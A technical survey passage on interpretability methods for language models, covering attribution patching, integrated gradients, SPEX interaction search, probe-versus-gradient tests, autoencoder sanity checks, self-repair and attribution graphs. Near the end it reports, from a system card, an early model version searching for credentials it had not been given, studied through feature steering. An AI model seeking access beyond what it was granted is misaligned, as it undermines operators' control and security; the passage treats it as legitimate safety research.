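Attribution patching extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line, so it is inaccurate when the score curves between a and a′. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as the exact effects. In one outlier the researchers examined, the score levelled off as the activation moved toward its value on the other prompt, so the initial slope overstated the total change. According to the paper's title, attribution patching still did better than an earlier automated method for finding circuits, so rough scores can be good enough for picking out important components.

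Estimated effects can match exact effects much less closely than this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that control robots. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the input, the estimate had the wrong sign. The near-perfect agreement in the clinical study therefore may not hold elsewhere. That agreement may be partly because the change was small, since removing one of 64 active features usually disturbs a network less than replacing a whole component.

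Attention can make the estimate too small. An attention module converts scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much information flows from each token. If a token has a weight of 0.01, the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. When an intervention raises the score by 4.6, the straight-line estimate of the weight's increase is therefore about 0.05, but the weight actually rises by 0.49, to about one half. This problem was fairly minor in the experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where replacing a complete activation had 90% of its usual effect even with the attention weights held fixed.

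Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where most of the error comes from. With δ = a′ − a, the exact effect is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the score, which measure how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For example, suppose F(a) = a − 0.4a² and a goes from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is also 1. The second derivative is −0.8, so the second term is −0.4, and adding it gives the correct effect of 0.6. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the estimate, which is 0.4 here. A value near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate.

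Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component being patched. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own and had almost no correlation with it. A component's own curvature is easy to calculate, but correcting neurons with it produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Calculating the whole network's curvature takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass and must be done separately for each component. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest scoring every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with poor reliability scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that split the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

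A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they put the same effort into checking the largest estimates. The method probably helps less with ranking, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate does not change their order from highest to lowest.

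Errors also recur across prompts. On factual-recall prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79%. These corrections are more useful for ranking because each component gets its own.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

All of these corrections bring the estimate closer to the exact effect of changing one component. But sometimes the exact effect is itself misleading. Suppose that two features x₁ and x₂ determine the output score

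F = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

and that both equal 1. Their sum is 2, but the score can't go above 1. Changing either feature slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing x₁ entirely also leaves it at 1, and so does removing x₂. Attribution and exact ablation agree perfectly that neither feature matters, although the score would fall to 0 without both of them. This is called saturation. It can happen when a network holds a second copy of the same information.

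Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, measure the slope along a whole path instead of only at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The attribution for feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path.

In the example, both features rise together from 0 to 1. The score rises until the halfway point, where it reaches its limit, so each gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the score at the end and the score at the start. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

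In practice, researchers take the gradient at a handful of points and average the results. Four evenly spaced points (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of the way along) are enough to give the right answer here. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies a version of the method to adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weight matrices. The researchers scaled up the adapters' contributions in seven steps, though the estimates had settled by the fourth. Scoring all the adapters together this way takes about seven times as much computation as a single gradient.

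The features have to rise together for this to work. If x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the score is 1 all the way and x₁ gets zero again. A separate path for each component also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters. The joint path, however, passes through states in which every feature is at, say, a third of its normal strength, and the network may never produce such states on real text.

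### Combinations of features

Integrated gradients recover the two features but not the relationship between them. The table compares the saturated score with two other scores that also equal 1 when both features are present and 0 when both are absent.

| Output score | Fall if x₁ is removed | Integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ | Separate effects of x₁ and x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
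| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients are identical in all three cases, but an analyst who wants to change the output needs to know which case applies. The first score changes only if both features are removed, while removing either feature reduces the third score to 0.

The last two columns come from the Möbius expansion, which splits the score into contributions from single features and from combinations. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The expansion assigns a number m(T) to every set T so that

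v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all sets T contained in S.

For the saturated score, v is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both, so each feature alone gets m = 1. These add up to 2, but the score with both is 1, so the pair gets m = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative interaction means the features are partly redundant, and a positive one means their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

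Scoring words one at a time can also hide their joint effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. A method that scores each word separately credits both with positive sentiment, even though neither is positive without the other.

Searching combinations of features is difficult because there are so many. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Limiting the search to small sets still leaves many to check, since 100 features form about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues say that earlier methods, which went through every combination up to a chosen size, could handle only about 20 parts of an input.

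### SPEX

SPEX finds the important combinations without checking them all. It assumes that only a small number of combinations have much effect (sparsity) and that these usually have few members. It was designed for parts of the input, such as words or sentences, and needs no access to a model's internals. It hides some parts, runs the model and records the score, then repeats this for thousands of carefully chosen selections of parts to hide.

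SPEX uses a Fourier expansion in place of the Möbius one:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| c_T, summed over all sets T.

The sign is positive when S contains an even number of T's members and negative when it contains an odd number. For the saturated example, the coefficients are 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each feature and for the pair. Switching to Fourier coefficients limits the effect of noise. A Möbius interaction among five parts adds and subtracts 32 scores, so their errors can accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average, which keeps small errors small. After the search, a simple formula converts the Fourier coefficients back into Möbius interactions.

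SPEX arranges the selections so that the Fourier coefficients fall into 256 bins, and it can calculate the total in each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To work out which combination that coefficient belongs to, SPEX can repeat the runs with "never" hidden wherever it was visible and visible wherever it was hidden. The bin's total changes sign if "never" belongs to the combination and stays the same if it doesn't.

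Testing each of 1,000 words in this way would identify the combination but take 1,000 sets of runs. SPEX instead flips groups of words, which it chooses with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged digital messages. For combinations of up to about five words, around 50 groups are enough. SPEX also sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways, so two combinations that share a bin in one sorting will probably be in different bins in another. Once it has identified a combination, it subtracts that combination's contribution from the other bins, which can reveal another combination.

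An input with n parts takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs in total, or roughly 25,000 for 100 parts and 38,000 for 1,000. The input is ten times as long in the second case but needs only about 1.5 times as many runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about long passages. They measured how well the combinations it found predicted the model's score on 10,000 new random selections. On short inputs, SPEX did about as well as methods that check every combination. On long inputs, where those methods can't run, it was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score each part separately. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

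*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much SPEX's agreement with annotators proves. The annotators listed relevant text without marking how the pieces combine, so agreement shows that SPEX found the right text but not that it found the right interactions. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

A test on a trick question gives more direct evidence about interactions. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which made it obvious that nobody should pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still got the answer wrong 92% of the time. SHAP, a popular method that scores words individually, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler,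 Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This suggests that the model had recognised the famous puzzle and given its usual answer. This is only one example, though, and replacing four words changes the text more than replacing two, so a comparison with other sets of four words would make the evidence more convincing.

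### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity, which they call hierarchy. When a combination matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. To check this, they took the strongest combinations that SPEX had found in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and removed one member at a time. The smaller combination was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

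ProxySPEX hides random selections of parts, records the model's scores, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and they need much less compute than the original model. A tree might first split on whether "never" is present and then, within one branch, on whether "fails" is present. The path through both splits represents an interaction between the two words. ProxySPEX can calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the original model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

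The use of trees also explains when the method fails. Suppose a score is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether just one of the words is present doesn't help predict the score, since the average is 0.5 either way. A tree that adds one split at a time gains little by splitting on either word first, so it may miss the interaction. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when important combinations have no important subsets.

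The researchers also applied ProxySPEX to a model's internal components. They measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 history questions while switching off 5,000 random selections of the 96 attention heads (the separate units within attention modules) in three of its layers. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the results to choose which heads to keep. On questions that hadn't been part of the search, the pruned model was more accurate than both a model pruned by scoring each head separately and the best of 5,000 random selections. There were only 111 of these questions, so a single answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer.

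It would be harder to do this for a dictionary, where thousands of features can be active on one prompt. One could choose a few hundred features by integrated gradients and search only those for interactions. In the saturated example, this would keep the pair of features that determines the output. Choosing by attribution would discard the pair, because both features have an attribution of zero.

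## Testing whether top-ranked features change the output

An attribution predicts how the output would change if someone changed a feature, so the direct way to test it is to change the feature and compare the result with the prediction. Guo and colleagues ran this test on four language models. They also tested a more common method, which ranks features by how closely their activity tracks the output across many prompts. They call these rankings observational because computing them requires only recorded activations and outputs, whereas attribution also requires the network's gradients.

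### What observation leaves open

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and an analyst has recorded activations of (1, 0) and (3, 0) on two prompts, with output scores of 2 and 6. The function F = 2a fits both records, but so does F = 2a + cb for any value of c, because b was zero both times. If the analyst steers by adding 1 to b, the output changes by c, which could be 5, −5 or zero, so no statistic calculated from the two records can determine even the sign of the effect.

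Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the planned intervention moves the activation even partly in a direction along which the observed activations never varied. The observations are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The proof assumes that the analyst knows little about the function apart from the observations. An analyst who can compute gradients knows more, since in the example the gradient would reveal c directly. More varied prompts also help because they leave fewer directions unexplored.

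### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

Varied prompts don't solve everything, though. The probe that Guo and colleagues study is a straight line fitted to predict the output score from how far the final token's activation points along a feature's direction. Multiplying the slope of this line by the size of an intervention gives a predicted change in the output. They show that

probe's prediction − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term.

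The curvature term, called the Stein residual, arises when the slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. Suppose the output is 0 until a feature's activity reaches 5, rises to 1 as the activity goes from 5 to 6, and then stays at 1. For two prompts with activities of 0 and 10, the best-fit line has a slope of 0.1. The probe therefore predicts that one more unit of activity will raise the output by 0.1, but it would not change the output on either prompt.

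The omitted-variable term arises when the feature is correlated with something else that affects the output. If features A and B are always equally active and the output depends only on B, a probe on A finds a strong relationship, but steering A alone has no effect. The term also covers token positions that the probe doesn't read. Ablating a feature that fires only on the word "Turkey" may change the answer, but a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change.

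The covariance term matters for ablation, where the size of the change depends on how active the feature was. Suppose a feature has activities of 4 and 0 on two prompts, and the output's sensitivity to it is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average activity by the average sensitivity gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the average effect of removing the feature is (4 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 2. If the sensitivities were swapped, the average effect would be 0.

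This formula compares the probe with the attribution, which is an estimate based on small changes. In the curvature example, removing the feature from the prompt where its activity is 10 would lower the output by 1. The probe correctly predicts this drop, but the gradient predicts no change. Guo and colleagues had to run the ablations to find out which is more accurate in real networks.

### The ablation results

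The researchers used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The output score was the log-probability of the correct answer. They fitted each probe only to prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, because otherwise the probe would mostly have picked up differences between answers.

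The researchers found candidates using FDFI, a statistical method that looks for features whose activity helps predict the output. They then ablated each candidate on its own and compared the resulting change with the two predictions. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Gradient: average error | Probe: average error |
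|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's scores of 17–35% are worse than a coin toss partly because of how they are calculated. They cover only ablations that changed the output, and a prediction of no change counts as a miss. The probe predicts no change whenever a feature is inactive at the last token, so the low scores don't mean that it usually predicts the wrong direction.

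Guo and colleagues improved the probe by averaging each feature's activity over the whole prompt. It then almost never missed a feature entirely, but its predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and were typically several times too large.

The gradient predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.94 for GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

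In a separate test, the researchers steered features in small steps, and the attribution had the correct sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This is almost guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, so larger steps are more informative. When the researchers moved the activation along an FDFI-selected feature's direction by as much as the feature's highest observed activity, the sign was still correct in about 95 to 98% of cases. At five times that distance, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the features.

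### Activity rankings against effect rankings

An analyst who has time to inspect only one feature wants the ranking to put the most influential one first. Guo and colleagues checked how often this happened in 28 combinations of model and task. They considered only the features that FDFI had already selected, and defined the most influential as the one with the largest steering response per unit of change. Picking one of these features at random would find the most influential one in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations on average.

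| Size of the steering step | Attribution | FDFI score | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 × highest activity | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 × highest activity | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 × highest activity | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The observational rankings did about as well as chance. FDFI may still be good at narrowing thousands of features down to a shortlist, but its scores didn't help order the shortlist by effect. Attribution's advantage nearly disappeared at the largest step, so an analyst who plans to steer with large steps can't rely on a ranking that was accurate for small ones.

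This comparison used the same prompts to calculate the attributions and measure the responses. In a stricter test, the researchers chose sets of up to ten features on four fifths of the evaluation prompts, then ablated each set's features together on the remaining fifth. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and on Gemma-2-2B FDFI's sets had larger effects on average.

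In the "Turkish" example from these experiments, ablating FDFI's 23rd feature changed the probability of the answer far more than ablating its top feature did. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, using a rule that allowed only tasks on which attribution had found the more influential set of features, and only one task qualified. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Turkish" by about five percentage points, but on two similar prompts it raised "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. None of these ablations changed the model's preferred answer.

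The experiments cover one layer per model, use tasks with short, known answers, and include only about two dozen combinations of feature and task for Llama. The researchers planned the single-feature ablations in advance but designed the comparisons of rankings and sets after seeing the overall results. They also point out that an attribution concerns one specified intervention. A feature with a large attribution may not be necessary for the behaviour or the only mechanism behind it, and a larger effect on the answer may not make a feature more useful for a given purpose.

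### Randomisation tests

A feature can change the output without being a unit that the network uses. The attribution formula works for any direction in activation space, including a random one, so accurate attributions are not evidence that the dictionary is good. To test for this problem, researchers randomise part of the system and check whether the results get worse.

The idea became well known through image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues argued that a saliency map can help to debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or progressively throughout the network, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared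 the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both had done well on other measures.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) narrowed this criticism by finding that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The attribution formula for features leaves them unmodified, unlike guided backpropagation.

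*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test, arguing that its outcome depends on the images. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph of one object may be a poor test, because a trained network and a random one could both highlight the object's outline.

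Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to dictionaries. They trained three baseline autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, each with one part held at or near its random starting values. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined when each feature fired.

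The table gives results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how accurately the best single feature detects a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers replaced some feature activations on a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

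| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing result is most relevant here because editing is an intervention. The method learns which features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can apparently find a combination that works even when the feature directions are still close to their random starting values. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the individual features are meaningful. Automated descriptions also did similarly well on both dictionaries, predicting when a feature would fire with 90% accuracy for the trained autoencoder and 88% for the one with a nearly random decoder.

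Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained autoencoders. They compare the autoencoders with the best baseline on each measure separately, and no single baseline in the table comes close on all three. Across their models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each comparison had only three training runs per variant.

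The strongest baseline is also only partly random, because its directions can change as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. This leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a learned direction, the editing score was still 0.68, so the test is easy to pass with very little learning.

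Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that an autoencoder may learn useful groups of features rather than meaningful individual ones. They answer that analysts label and steer features individually. They also tried probes with five features instead of one, and the best baselines were still only 3 to 8% behind the autoencoders. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders.

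In an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder and often got description and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. None of these experiments tested attribution rankings, but they show why an analyst needs a random comparison before drawing strong conclusions from a successful intervention.

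### How interventions can mislead

Even with a good dictionary, an intervention can push a network into states that no real input produces. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by their highest observed activity, the model's top choice for the first token of its answer changed in 5 to 22% of runs, depending on the model. When they steered five times as far, it changed in 30 to 68%. Some of those changes may reflect a feature's normal role, but others may come from general disruption that steering equally far in a random direction would also have caused.

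Ablation can make an important component look minor, because later layers may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that some late MLP layers normally push down the most likely token. If such a layer pushes less hard after an ablation removes support for that token, the ablation will seem to have little effect.

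Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They tested the models on the full range of text used in training, whereas earlier research had used narrow sets of prompts. Later components again made up for part of the loss. The amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. When it did, removing a head that supported an answer would make that answer more likely.

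One of the two mechanisms they identified is rescaling. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), where the first number measures support for the answer. Its length is 5, so the support after rescaling is 3/5 = 0.6. A head that wrote (1, 1) accounts for 0.2 of this. But removing the head leaves (2, 3), which has a length of about 3.61, so the support falls only to 0.55. Rescaling offsets about three quarters of the expected loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. In the other mechanism, a small set of neurons changes its output when the head is missing.

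Attribution partly accounts for how later layers respond, because the gradient includes their responses to small changes. It does not capture a response that begins only when a component is removed entirely.

An effect can also change direction with the strength of the intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, describes how an early version of the model lacked the access it needed for a task and searched for credentials it hadn't been given. The researchers replayed the situation many times while steering a feature for unsafe and risky code. Lowering the feature made the model less likely to search, as expected if the feature promoted the behaviour, but raising it moderately also reduced the searching.

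With the feature lowered, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the unwanted action. With the feature raised, it often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. An analyst who changed the feature in only one direction, or who measured only how often the model searched for credentials, would have misunderstood what the feature does.

Combining the results from the two directions could hide the effect. Suppose the model takes the action in 60% of runs without steering and in 20% after the feature is either raised or lowered (these numbers are invented). Steering responses are usually measured as the result of raising the feature minus the result of lowering it, which here is 20 − 20 = 0. The gradient could also be close to zero, because the rate of the action is near its peak without steering. Attribution would then rank this feature near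 the bottom, although changing it in either direction prevents most of the unwanted actions.

In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderately strengthening a feature made the unwanted action more likely, but strengthening it further made the action less likely. The company suggests that such features represent both the action and disapproval of it, so a moderate increase prompts the action and a larger one triggers refusal. It cites as evidence that the ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature all represented negative emotions. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so this is modest support. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so a steering result from an early version may not hold for the released model.

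### Checks that a ranking should pass

The first check is to measure the features' effects on held-out prompts. Picking the largest of several hundred estimates favours features whose effects happened to be large on the prompts used for the ranking. If a feature's effect shrinks sharply on new prompts, its high rank was partly luck. The new prompts should also vary in wording, since the feature behind "Turkish" had a much weaker effect when the country and phrasing changed.

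The analyst should also compare the top-ranked feature with random features that are active on the same prompts, scaling the interventions to the same size. If its rank were meaningless, the top-ranked feature would have a larger effect on held-out prompts than all 99 of 99 random features about one time in a hundred. Separately, the analyst can test whether the learned features are any better than arbitrary ones by comparing the top-ranked feature with random directions outside the dictionary.

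A steering test should use several strengths in both directions, from a small fraction of the feature's normal activity up to its usual maximum. It's best to report the results for raising and lowering the feature separately and to read some of the outputs. In the Mythos case, the rate of unwanted actions fell in both directions, and only reading the outputs showed that the model was refusing in one direction and working normally in the other.

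Finally, the analyst should ablate the leading features together as well as one at a time, because features that can substitute for each other, like the pair in the saturation example, may show an effect only when both are ablated. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature alone made "Italian" slightly more likely, but ablating it with nine others made "Italian" less likely. Ten features form only 45 pairs, so testing every pair takes little compute, though it can miss a substitute that ranked too low to be included.

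## Tracing chains of operations through the network

Even a ranked list that contains all the right features doesn't show how they work together. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a Dallas feature and a Texas feature each have an attribution of 2. The Dallas feature might act only by activating the Texas feature, which then raises the score for "Austin", or the two features might raise the score separately. Ablating both would lower the score by 2 in the first case and by 4 in the second, but the ranked list is the same in both cases. An analyst who wants to know whether the model worked out the state or simply associates Dallas with Austin has to find out which features act through others.

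### Removing edges

Early automated methods treated a network as a graph whose nodes were attention heads and MLPs. An edge ran from each module to every later module that received its output. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which starts at the output and works backwards. For each edge, it replaces the signal passing along that edge with the signal from a contrasting prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

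Each test takes a forward pass, so a network with 30,000 edges could need 30,000 passes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared ACDC with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects instead. This method applies the attribution patching formula to each edge, taking the gradient at the input of the receiving module. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all edges, but the estimates go wrong in the same ways as those for single components.

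Both methods can show that an MLP matters without showing what it computes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that components this large play many unrelated roles. They instead use attribution graphs, which have features as nodes and describe the computation for a single prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which uses features to compute the MLPs' outputs. The replacement is approximate. With 10 million features, the version for the research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, because easier prompts would have raised the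 figure.

They then correct the substitute model separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each transcoder prediction and the true MLP output, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also record the attention weights and the divisors the network uses for rescaling, and hold both constant. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

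Holding these quantities constant makes the direct effects between features linear. An attention head multiplies the information from each token by a weight that depends on the activations, so doubling a feature could more than double its effect on the head's output. Fixing the weight makes that effect exactly double. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

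The nodes of the graph are the features active at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t),

where a_s is the activity of the source. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from source to target, which can run through the residual stream and the attention heads but not through other features.

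For example, suppose a "capital" feature has an activity of 2 on the word "capital". At the last word of the prompt, one attention head gives "capital" a weight of 0.3, and each unit of activity it carries adds 1.5 to the score of a "say a capital" feature. Another head gives the word a weight of 0.1 and adds 1 per unit. The edge between the two features then has a weight of 2 × (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.1. All the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold, so the graph accounts for the whole score, although part of it may come from error nodes. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges.

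### Adding up the paths

A feature can affect the output directly, through one other feature or through a long chain. To combine these routes, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and divide each one by the total entering its target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. If P is the matrix of these shares, P² covers paths with two steps, P³ covers paths with three, and the total influence is

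T = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. When several next tokens are plausible, the researchers average a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

Here is a small graph with two features, A and B, and one error node. The shares are in brackets.

| Target | From A | From B | From the error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 (0.6) | −2 (0.4) | 0 |
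| Feature A | none | 2 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) |

Feature A's influence on the output is 0.6. Feature B has a direct share of 0.4 and also supplies half of A's input, so its total influence is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The error node supplies the other half of A's input and acts only through A, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Influence ranks B above A, but ablation, which measures how much the output changes when a feature is removed, would rank A above B. The output score is 3 − 2 = 1. Removing A lowers it to −2, a change of 3. Removing B eliminates the −2 but also halves A's activity, which reduces A's contribution to 1.5 (as long as A stays above its threshold). The score rises to 1.5, a change of only 0.5, because B's two effects nearly cancel. Influence misses this cancellation because it measures how much of the computation passes through a feature and ignores signs.

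Ablating a feature with more influence usually changes the model's output more, though. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in output better than direct edges alone did, and direct edges predicted it better than activity did.

### Pruning

With around a hundred features active on each token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. In the example, the edge from B to A scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They keep the top-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

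Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but that is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table shows the trade-off between graph size and completeness for a prompt in which the research model completes an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, not counting error nodes.

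| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. The removed nodes had the least influence on this one output, and they could include a weak pathway that an analyst looking for unwanted behaviour would want to see.

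### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs and a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was the sentence about Dallas. They labelled the influential features and grouped related ones by hand. The Texas group, for instance, included a feature that responds to law and government in Texas, a distinction that doesn't matter for this prompt.

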